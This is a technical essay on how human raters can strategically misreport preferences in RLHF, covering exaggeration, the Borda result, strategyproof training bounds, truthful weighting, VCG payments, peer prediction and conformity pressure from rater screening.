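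No published experiment appears to have tested whether human raters free-ride across attributes. The raters in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments were simulated and followed the preferences they were given. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. Ordinary accuracy checks are unlikely to reveal free-riding. Developers usually test a reward model on human labels held back from training, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that such a test can't detect a distortion that affects both sets of labels. That warning concerns raters under strain, but it applies equally to raters who misreport in the same way throughout. An experiment would probably have to assign preferences to participants and pay them according to how the trained model behaves, because otherwise researchers couldn't distinguish a strategic label from an unusual preference.

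## Exaggerated ratings and the limits of strategyproof training

The utilitarian rule is strategyproof as long as voters can only approve or reject each option. A panel that adds up rewards can still decide each attribute separately, but its raters report how strongly they prefer one answer to another, so they can always exaggerate.

Suppose Anna prefers answer 1 to answer 2 by 2 points, while Boris and Chen each prefer answer 2 by 0.4. If the points are added, answer 1 wins by 2 to 0.8. But if Boris claims to prefer answer 2 by 3 points, answer 2 wins by 3.4 to 2. In a majority vote, answer 2 would win and nobody could gain by lying, but the result would ignore how much Anna cares.

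### Exaggeration in pooled comparisons

Raters who only compare answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest Anna picks answer 1 about 88 per cent of the time, and Boris and Chen each pick answer 2 about 60 per cent of the time. The table assumes that all three label this pair equally often and that the trained model chooses between the two answers in the same proportions as the labels.

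| Who always picks their favourite | How often the model gives answer 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% |
| Boris | 43% |
| Boris and Chen | 29% |
| All three | 33% |

Anna can exaggerate too, but she has less room to do so because she already picks her favourite most of the time. When all three exaggerate, the model gives answer 1 only a third of the time, although that answer is worth 1.2 points more to the panel as a whole.

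In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that scaling up one's preferences always pays in their model of pooled training, as long as honest raters sometimes pick the answer they like less. Each query $z$ in the model is a pair of answers. Write $\alpha_z$ for the list of differences between the first answer's attributes and the second's, and $\theta_v$ for the weights that rater $v$ truly puts on the attributes. The rater then prefers the first answer by $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_v$. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a model with weights $\theta$ picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$. Its *impact* is

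$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

This measures how much more of each attribute the model delivers than a coin toss would, and rater $v$'s welfare is $\theta_v \cdot \psi(\theta)$.

Now let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favour the first answer. The search for the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ ends where a small change no longer lowers the penalty, which means that

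$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\Big] = 0$$

On average, then, the fitted model delivers exactly the mix of attributes that the labels selected. If rater $v$ supplies the same share $\lambda_v$ of the labels on every query and labels according to reported weights $\theta'_v$, it follows that

$$\psi(\hat\theta) = \sum_v \lambda_v \, \psi(\theta'_v)$$

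The impact of the pooled model is the average of the impacts that the raters' reports would have had separately.

This identity makes the rater's problem simple. Rater $v$'s report affects only one term of the sum, so the best report is the one that would serve $v$ best if the developers trained the model on nobody else. An honest report doesn't do that, because a model with $v$'s true weights sometimes picks the answer $v$ likes less. Multiplying the weights by a factor $\nu$ makes such choices rarer, and the resulting welfare rises at the rate

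$$\lambda_v\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_v)^2 \, \sigma'(\nu\, \alpha_z \cdot \theta_v)\Big] > 0$$

This is positive for every $\nu$, so a rater does better by doubling their weights than by reporting them honestly, and better still by tripling them. No report is optimal, but only because the theorem restricts reports to finite weights. A real rater can reach the limit by picking their favourite every time.

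Exaggeration is a much easier lie than free-riding because it requires no knowledge of the other raters and, in this model, can't backfire. But the gain may be tiny. On a panel of 2,387 raters, as in Community Alignment, someone who would honestly pick their favourite 60 per cent of the time can, by exaggerating, make the model choose it only about 0.02 percentage points more often. Decisive raters can gain even less, because they already pick their favourite nearly every time.

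If raters always pick their favourite, they have no room to exaggerate, and pooled training becomes strategyproof in this model. It then works like a lottery that answers each query with a random rater's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting welfare loss has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a few people have a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. That pattern didn't arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, and the loss was limited.

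### The Borda count

The condition behind the averaging identity also explains an older and better-known result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If each answer $y$ has its own freely chosen reward $r(y)$, the best fit satisfies

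$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher Borda count also has the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that raters have an incentive to misreport, based on what voting theorists already knew about the Borda count. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, and three rank blue above red and red above green. A colour gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another colour, so red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five voters rank blue first. If two of those three claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins.

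These lies involve only yes-or-no comparisons, which seem to leave no room for lying in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model. The difference is in how the developers use the reward model. If the trained model had to choose between the answers in pairs like those in the training data, the two liars would be worse off whenever it chose between red and green, because they really prefer red. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer never has to make that choice, so their false labels don't hurt them.

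Later work has narrowed the Borda result and proposed alternatives. The result requires a separate reward for each answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda count can't be carried out in general when rewards have to be linear in a fixed set of attributes. Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Blue would rank first in the colour example.

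*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lets developers choose the voting rule deliberately, by replacing the usual training penalty with one that approximates the Copeland or Kemeny rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups of raters in proportion to their size. These proposals change who wins a disagreement, but neither guarantees that honest reporting is a rater's best strategy. As An and Du note, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to learned voting rules too.

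### Lying to separate reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues study training methods that keep each rater's data separate. In their model, $k$ is the number of raters rather than issues, and each rater labels $n$ comparisons that the developers chose in advance. The vector $\phi(a)$ lists the $d$ known attributes of an answer $a$, and rater $v$'s reward for the answer is the weighted sum $\theta_v \cdot \phi(a)$. A strategic rater chooses false weights and then labels the comparisons as an honest rater with those weights would, including the occasional inconsistent choice.

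Two existing methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof even with unlimited data. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the raters' total reward while allowing for errors in estimating it. Both proofs use the same two answers, whose attributes could be called detail and friendliness. Answer a has half a unit of each, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no friendliness.

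Rater 1 cares only about detail, with a weight of 1, but claims to dislike friendliness as strongly as they like detail. Rater 2 honestly reports caring only about friendliness in the first proof, and giving detail and friendliness a weight of one half each in the second.

| | Answer a | Answer b | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, both honest | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | a |
| Total reward, after the lie | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | b |
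| Lowest reward, both honest | 0.5 | 0.375 | a |
| Lowest reward, after the lie | 0 | 0.375 | b |

Either way, rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Rescaling each report so that its squared weights add up to 1 wouldn't stop the lie from working under Pessimistic Social Welfare, since answer b would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

### A preference for something nobody cares about

Another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows how much damage one rater can do. It works with any number of raters, but this version uses five. Rater 1 cares only about humour and the other four care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. No one cares about bullet points.

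| | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points | Total reward, all honest | Total reward, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 3.98 |

Rater 1 pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 4, the highest the method allows. The reported total for answer b then exceeds that of answer a, so the developers train the model to give an inaccurate answer full of bullet points. Rater 1 gains 0.1, while the panel's true total falls from 3.96 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the humour in answer b can be arbitrarily slight, so a rater can destroy almost all of the panel's welfare for almost no gain.

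Ordinary exaggeration would have failed here. If rater 1 had claimed a weight of 4 for humour, answer b would have scored only 0.4. The lie works because answer b has a lot of another quality, which rater 1 can pretend to want.

Rater 1's strategy is almost the reverse of free-riding. A free-rider like Boris hides a real preference on an issue that goes his way regardless, whereas Rater 1 invents a preference about bullet points, and the answer now has them as a result. Rater 1 gains influence by appearing to have a lot at stake, not by being compensated. The attributes are linked only because the available answers combine humour with bullet points.

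The example also depends on raters being able to report preferences of very different strengths. Rater 1 claims to care as much as the other four combined. If the developers rescaled every report to the same length, no lie by rater 1 could make answer b win.

### What full strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that developers can't eliminate every profitable lie without giving up a lot of welfare. On a scale where each rater's favourite answer is worth 1, every strategyproof training method has a worst case in which average welfare is at least

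$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

below the best possible. The policy then achieves at most $1/k$ of the optimal welfare, which is a fifth with five raters and a tenth with ten. Better data doesn't help, because the result holds even if the developers know every reported weight exactly.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each of the $m$ candidates becomes an answer with its own attribute, so raters can value each answer separately. A voter's ranking becomes a set of weights on these attributes: 1 for the favourite, $1-\delta$ for the second choice and $\delta(m-j)$ for the candidate in any lower place $j$, where $\delta$ is tiny. Each voter therefore values their top two almost equally and the rest very little. The candidate whose answer the training method selects wins the election, so if the training method is strategyproof, the election is too.

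By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a voting rule must either always elect one particular voter's favourite or have at most two candidates who can ever win. Both possibilities can turn out badly:

- If rater 1 is the dictator, let rater 1 rank A first and B second, while everybody else ranks B first and A last. The method selects A, for a total reward of 1, although B would have given $k - \delta$.
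- If only two answers can ever win, let all the raters agree that those two are the worst. The total reward is then close to zero, when it could have been $k$.

Choosing by lottery doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore consider a case where each rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to everyone. This second choice is the obvious compromise, but a dictator never selects it, and with enough candidates, the rules limited to two rarely include it.

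A group in which all but one member agree, or in which everyone has the same second choice, is quite ordinary. The result is severe because strategyproofness is a demanding standard and the raters may have any preferences. It doesn't contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues' finding that a separate vote on each query is strategyproof, since each of those votes is between two answers and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three.

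### The median algorithm

Further assumptions can therefore make room for a better method. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average attribute levels a policy can reach form a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. In practice, this means that the model can set each attribute anywhere within its range, whatever it does about the others. They then propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The algorithm has seven lines:

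1. Take the raters one at a time.
2. Compute the MLE of the rater's weights.
3. Around this estimate, mark out all the weights that the rater's labels don't rule out.
4. Continue until every rater has such a region.
5. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each attribute. Collect the medians from all possible picks.
6. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these medians gives it.
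7. Return the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The last two lines are the pessimistic part. Suppose the median weight for humour could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, and humour can range from −1 to 1. The policy then keeps humour at 0, because moving it in either direction might lower the reward.

With perfect information, the algorithm is exactly strategyproof. As in the fixed-budget example, the policy depends only on the sign of each attribute's pooled weight. If a rater likes humour but the median report is negative, exaggerating that liking leaves the median unchanged, as with graded judgments, and reporting a dislike can only lower it.

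Estimation errors weaken this guarantee. A rater who likes humour slightly may produce labels that suggest a slight dislike, and could avoid this by exaggerating. With probability at least $1-p$, the gain from any lie is at most

$$C \, \kappa_v \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/p)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves this limit. The factor $\kappa_v$ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some attribute that policies can vary, for example because the two answers were always equally funny. The comparisons have to cover every attribute well, since a lie might lead to any policy.

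Raters may still exaggerate under this algorithm, but their exaggeration does no harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater never reverses the sign of a weight if the rater's strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other raters report. Overstating a weight with the correct sign only makes the algorithm less likely to get that sign wrong.

If everyone is honest, average welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

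$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/p)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/p)}{n}}\;\max_v c_v$$

where $c_v$ measures how well rater $v$'s comparisons cover the best policy. The same limit applies if raters exaggerate in the harmless way. The second term covers estimation error, and it grows with the number of raters unless each of them labels more. To keep it small, $n$ has to be large compared with $k^2$. Leaving constants aside, a panel of 100 would need well over 10,000 comparisons from each person, whereas the raters in Ali and colleagues' study judged five answers each. This is only an upper limit, so the algorithm may do better, but the guarantee is of little use to panels of that kind.

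The first term covers the difference between the median and the average. The guarantee that it vanishes as the panel grows holds when preferences are spread evenly around their average. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average for any distribution of preferences without heavy tails, which is too general. If 60 per cent of raters give humour a weight of −0.2 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1, the median stays at −0.2 and the average at 0.28, however many raters join. The policy then avoids humour, although the panel would be better off with it.

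The median makes exaggeration useless by ignoring how far a report lies from the middle, so an honest rater with a strong preference also loses influence. Minorities with strong preferences lose out in the same way when pooled raters always pick their favourites. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows that the median can also waste expertise. When one rater is more accurate than the others, it can keep making errors indefinitely, even if everyone is honest.

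### When attributes compete

The hyperrectangle assumption fails if more of one attribute leaves less room for another. Suppose a model fills answers of a fixed length with worked examples, background or a mixture of the two. For any pair of pooled weights, the best policy fills the whole answer with whichever type of content has the higher weight.

| | Worked examples | Background |
|---|---|---|
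| Rater 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Median, all honest | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Median if rater 1 reports 0 for background | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If everyone reports honestly, the model writes only background, which is worth 0.5 to rater 1. Rater 1 can't raise the median for worked examples, because their report is already the highest, but they can lower the median for background by underrating it. The model then writes only worked examples, which are worth 0.6 to rater 1, while the panel's total falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Rater 1 hides a real preference, as a free-rider would, but gives up the background to get the worked examples. If the model had room for both in full, it would include both, since all the weights are positive, and rater 1 would have no reason to lie.

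The assumption is about averages over all prompts, so a conflict on only some of them is enough to violate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. A reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts. One trained on judgments of harmlessness did so for under 4 per cent, but on ordinary prompts it was no better than chance at predicting which answer people found more helpful. The attributes clearly compete when a request is harmful, because an answer that does what the user asks can't also be harmless.

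## How weights, screening and payments change the value of dissent

Free-riding works when a rule gives more say to members who seem to have lost. A panel can instead give less say to members who disagree with the result, on the theory that they are probably careless or mistaken. Falsely voting against the result then lowers a member's say instead of raising it.

In the four-voter example of sequential PAV, voter 1 falsely opposed a on the first issue and kept a weight of 1 while the other three dropped to 1/2, which let voter 1 win the second issue. If the panel instead halved a voter's weight after each disagreement with the result, the same false vote would reduce voter 1's weight to 1/2 and leave the others at 1. Voter 1's choice on the second issue, b, would then lose by 1.5 to 2, whereas honest ballots would have produced a tie.

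A panel could use PAV's weights but halve them for each disagreement. Voter 1 would then have a weight of 1 × 1/2 after lying on the first issue and 1/2 × 1 after voting honestly, so the lie gains nothing. But someone who honestly opposed a would also have a weight of 1/2, the same as the people who won, and would lose the extra weight that PAV was meant to give them as compensation. The panel can't both penalise free-riders and compensate honest losers, because they submit the same ballot.

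### Conforming to keep influence

Penalties for disagreement also create a new reason to lie. Suppose five raters decide first whether answers should cite sources and then whether the tone should be formal or friendly. Raters 1, 2 and 3 want citations, and raters 4 and 5 don't. Raters 1 and 2 want a formal tone, the other three want a friendly one, and ties go to formal. If everyone is honest, citations win and raters 4 and 5 drop to half weight. The vote on tone is then tied at 2 to 2, so the panel chooses formal, although three of its five members wanted friendly. If rater 4 instead pretends to want citations, they keep their full weight and the friendly tone wins 2.5 to 2.

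Rater 4 has done the reverse of free-riding, by falsely supporting an option that they dislike and that wins anyway. Neither lie changes the result on its own issue, but free-riding makes support for the winner look weaker than it is, while conforming, as Rater 4 did, makes it look stronger.

Developers who weight raters by reliability usually estimate the weights statistically. A method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 treats the right answers as unknown. A simple version starts from the majority's answers, estimates how often each rater agrees with them, gives more weight to those who agree more, works out the answers again and repeats this until nothing changes. If raters make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and a rater is right with probability $q$, the appropriate weight is

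$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A rater who seems to be right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, over five times the 0.41 of someone who seems to be right 60 per cent of the time. Below 50 per cent the weight is negative, so the method counts the rater's vote as evidence for the opposite answer. Reversing a vote makes sense for a witness who keeps getting facts wrong, but much less sense for a rater with unusual tastes.

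*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, May 2026) shows that strategic raters can manipulate such weights too. They can side with the majority to look more reliable, and so gain influence without being accurate.

### Checking reports against the facts

Hao and Duan instead have the platform find out who was right. Their paper extends an earlier one, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024). In their model, a platform such as a navigation app asks workers which of two answers is correct, for example whether a certain road is congested. Each worker has a private estimate of the probability that the first answer is correct, but may report a different one. The platform trains a language model on the weighted average of the reports. It later learns the correct answer, for instance from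 road sensors, and adjusts the workers' weights before the next round. Workers want to maximize their total weight over all rounds because weight brings influence or pay.

A badly chosen adjustment invites lies. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, and a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of it, 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A worker who is 60 per cent sure can expect a weight of 0.3 by saying so, but 0.6 by claiming to be at least 80 per cent sure. Hao and Duan use this update instead:

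$$w_v^{t+1} = w_v^t \left( 1 - \alpha \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} (r_{v,j} - p_j)^2 \right)$$

Here $w_v^t$ is worker $v$'s weight in round $t$, $r_{v,j}$ is the worker's report on question $j$, $p_j$ is the truth, $m$ is the number of questions in the round and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If a worker believes that the first answer is correct with probability $b$ and reports $r$, the expected squared error is

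$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = (r-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

This is smallest when $r = b$, so an honest report gives the worker the highest expected weight, which is what truthfulness means in this model. Whether a method is truthful depends on the exact form of the update. Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially as the same error grows, isn't truthful, because a confident worker can gain by exaggerating.

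The platform compares itself with the worker who turns out to be the most accurate over all rounds. Its regret is the extra squared error of its weighted average. With $N$ workers and $T$ rounds, Hao and Duan prove that regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Under the reliability weights described above, and under the median, it may never do so. The guarantee takes a while to become useful, though. With 50 workers and 500 rounds, it limits average regret to about 0.19, while somebody who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have an average error of only 0.25. A second version of the method, which asks only one worker per round, has a guarantee that improves at the same rate.

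In simulations with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. This is a good result for questions about traffic, but on questions of taste it would let one rater decide the outcome almost alone. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to say whether radio channels were busy or idle. Their method improved the model more than any of the alternatives, including the median, while Hedge and reliability weights eventually made it worse than before training. The reports came from a dataset of radio measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how human raters would respond to the incentives.

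The method would also do little to stop someone like Boris, who cares about how the model behaves. With 50 workers, 500 rounds and 20 questions per round, the recommended step size is about 0.083. At that step size, a worker who is 90 per cent sure that an answer is correct but reports 0 loses only about a third of one per cent of their weight on average. The theorem covers workers who care only about their weight, and a worker who also wanted the model to behave differently might accept that loss.

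A larger limitation is that the platform needs a truth to check reports against. Occasional errors in the checks do little harm. If the probability that a check is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ whatever the workers report, then their best reports differ from their beliefs by at most $\varepsilon$. But if the platform uses the majority's opinion as the truth, a worker's best report is a forecast of that opinion. A worker who finds an answer rude, but is 90 per cent sure that most others will find it polite, should then report 0.9 for "polite".

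### Paying for influence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile even when there is no truth to check. The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that their report causes the others. If $\hat R_j(y)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for outcome $y$, and $y^*$ is the chosen outcome, person $v$ pays

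$$\max_y \sum_{j \ne v} \hat R_j(y) \; - \; \sum_{j \ne v} \hat R_j(y^*)$$

In the earlier example, Anna prefers answer 1 by 2 points, and Boris and Chen each prefer answer 2 by 0.4. Suppose that a point is worth one euro. If everyone is honest, answer 1 wins. Anna pays 0.80 euros, because without her answer 2 would have won, which would have been worth 0.80 euros to Boris and Chen together. Boris and Chen pay nothing. If Boris claims to prefer answer 2 by 3 points, it wins by 3.4 to 2, but he has to pay 1.60 euros for an improvement worth 0.40 euros to him.

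Honesty is always a best strategy here, because a person's true value minus the payment equals

$$R_v(y^*) + \sum_{j \ne v} \hat R_j(y^*) \; - \; \max_y \sum_{j \ne v} \hat R_j(y)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $v$'s own report. The first two add up to the total that the mechanism maximises when $v$ is honest, so a lie can only make it choose an outcome that is worse for $v$. Unlike the median, VCG also accounts for how strongly people feel. Free-riding gains nothing, since the mechanism doesn't compensate anyone for apparent losses. Dissent requires a payment only if it changes the result, whereas a panel that weights raters by agreement penalises every disagreement.

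People often can't put a price on an outcome, but they can say which of two they prefer. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, therefore ask each person to make $K$ comparisons, estimate their costs with the Bradley-Terry model and compute the VCG outcome and payments from the estimates. Estimation errors leave some room for profitable lies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from lying is at most of the order of

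$$d \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

where $d$ is the number of attributes that determine a person's costs. Minor factors aside, four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The theorem requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons per person, which is over 15 for five attributes.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that adjust their heating or cooling when the electricity grid is strained. Each household answered 1,000 comparisons. When the planner paid households the costs inferred from their answers, exaggerating those costs raised a household's benefit by up to 0.22 dollars. Under VCG, none of the four distortions tested raised it by more than 0.03 dollars.

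The assumptions about money are harder to accept for AI raters. The model values everything in money and treats a person's benefit as the payment they receive minus their cost. On a panel, this would give more say to members who are willing to pay more, and they may just be richer. The planner also has to know how consistently each person chooses, because someone who picks one option 60 per cent of the time could have a weak preference or a strong one they express erratically. Landolt and colleagues suggest measuring this by offering people two identical allocations with different payments. Finally, VCG payments needn't balance, so the planner may lose money.

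VCG is also vulnerable to groups that coordinate their reports. If Boris and Chen both claim to prefer answer 2 by 3 points, it wins by 6 points to 2. Neither changes the result alone, since the other's claim already outweighs Anna's, so neither pays anything. An organised campaign could exploit this on a panel of any size.

### Paying raters to predict each other

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, also works without a known truth. It pays raters according to how well their reports predict another rater's. Suppose half of all answers are sound and every rater judges four out of five correctly. A rater who considers an answer sound should expect another rater to agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The scheme therefore treats the report "sound" as a 68 per cent forecast that the other rater will say "sound", and "unsound" as a 32 per cent forecast,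 and deducts the squared error from the rater's pay. If the others are honest, this rater can expect a deduction of about 0.22 for reporting "sound" and 0.35 for reporting "unsound".

But if all the raters always say "sound" without reading anything, the error is only 0.10. Honest reporting is a rater's best response when the others are honest, but it isn't the best strategy for the group as a whole. The calculation also assumes that a rater's own impression is a good guide to what others will think. Someone who knows that their taste is unusual can predict the others better than the scheme assumes, and would earn more by reporting the common taste. Peer prediction can therefore put the same pressure on a minority as agreement-based weights do.

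### What screening removes

Screening is the bluntest form of weighting, because it reduces a rater's weight to zero. The position paper by Ghafouri and colleagues shows how much screening can change. They analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation across random sets of prompts, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

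Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than those from the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but removing one half would move the panel's average by only about half as much, or some 6.6 points. The researchers calculated the 18.6 per cent of flipped majority verdicts mentioned in the opening section by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters. An appendix reports 17 changed verdicts with only consistent raters and 11 with only inconsistent ones. Whether such filtering produces a better reward model is still an open question.

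These figures show that screening can have a large effect, but they don't show that anyone was lying, because inconsistency isn't the same as dissent. A rater who thinks privacy warnings are overblown and gives every privacy prompt a 10 is consistent, and so is a free-rider who marks down every cited answer. A rater who separates mild privacy risks from serious ones gives more varied ratings and may look inconsistent. Honest people also contradict themselves. In PRISM, another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

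Other screens do measure agreement. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to use the choices that chatbot users make between two answers. They generate one answer with a stronger model and one with a weaker model, and estimate how attentive each user is from how often the user prefers the stronger model's answer. If people who pay attention prefer it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

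$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta \left( \mu - \frac{1}{2} \right)$$

In a simulation with $\mu = 0.74$, training on the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive produced a model that beat its starting version 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the filter. But all the attentive users in the simulation shared one taste, taken from a reward model. A real user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers, and carefully picks them 60 per cent of the time, would seem to be choosing at random, so their labels would be among the first removed.

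### What happens to raters who disagree

Some projects have written rules for excluding raters or scores that disagree with the rest. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team managed the raters and could exclude them for failing attention checks or for "low agreement with other annotators". The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 per cent. NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3, described earlier, drops the scores that differ most from the rest but doesn't remove the people who gave them.

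Through approval ratings, a rejection on one project can limit a rater's access to later ones. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade and deceive each other, recruited 247 people through the platform Prolific and required an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. Someone with 200 completed tasks could have at most two rejections and still qualify. If clients reject work because it differs from a reference answer, even a few honest disagreements could exclude a rater from such studies. The requirement doesn't show that clients reject work for this reason.

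The same study shows why disagreement is poor evidence of bad work. Despite the strict entry requirement, two raters who read the same transcript agreed on only 68 per cent of the questions in one part of the form and 76 per cent in the other. The researchers also read 48 cases in which raters had rejected an automated scorer's verdict. The scorer had clearly broken its own rubric in 12 cases, and almost all the other disagreements came from ambiguities in the rubric. On three persuasion techniques, for example, the raters tended to follow the written definitions, while the scorer followed somewhat broader examples. A rule against disagreeing with the reference answers would have penalised those raters for following the definitions.

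Hesitation is another innocent cause of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of answers before choosing one. Disagreement was more common among people who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which suggests they found the choice difficult.

Agreement doesn't prove that raters took care. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it* reports that OpenAI removed contractors from projects after discovering that they had used AI to do reviews intended for humans. Contractors who consult the same chatbot will probably often agree with each other, so a screen based on agreement might favour them over people who do the work themselves.

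There is good evidence that some online workers lie to get work. Hao and Duan cite studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk falsely claimed the background or equipment that a task required. These workers lied about themselves, though, not in their ratings. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems of data workers in the United States. Workers who could lose their income and don't know how a client judges them have an obvious reason to give the answer they expect most others to give.

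Nobody appears to have measured how often AI raters conform to avoid losing work. Researchers have measured how much screening changes the labels, and they have documented rules that allow projects to exclude raters for low agreement. It is inferred from the incentives that some raters lose work because of honest dissent and that others conform to avoid this. As for the other risks to a free-rider, researchers have used simulations to estimate losses caused by the voting rule itself, while the risk of social disapproval rests on a plausible argument.

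Conformity would be hard to detect in the published data, because datasets often contain only the combined label. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that if 40 per cent of Arabic speakers find a statement offensive and 60 per cent don't, a label of "not hate speech" erases a fact about those communities. The pressure for clean labels also leads researchers to prefer questions on which raters will agree. The paper recommends publishing each rater's labels alongside the combined ones and testing models under several ways of combining them. Individual labels would show how much open disagreement remained, though not who had conformed.

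A panel can avoid much of the pressure to conform by testing raters only on questions with a known answer, such as whether a source supports a claim, and using the resulting weights only for similar questions. Errors about sources would then not reduce anyone's say on tone. If the panel used the same weights for tone, raters would have a stronger reason not to free-ride on accuracy, because marking a correct answer as wrong would reduce their influence over tone. But people who are good at checking sources would also have more say over how friendly the assistant should be.
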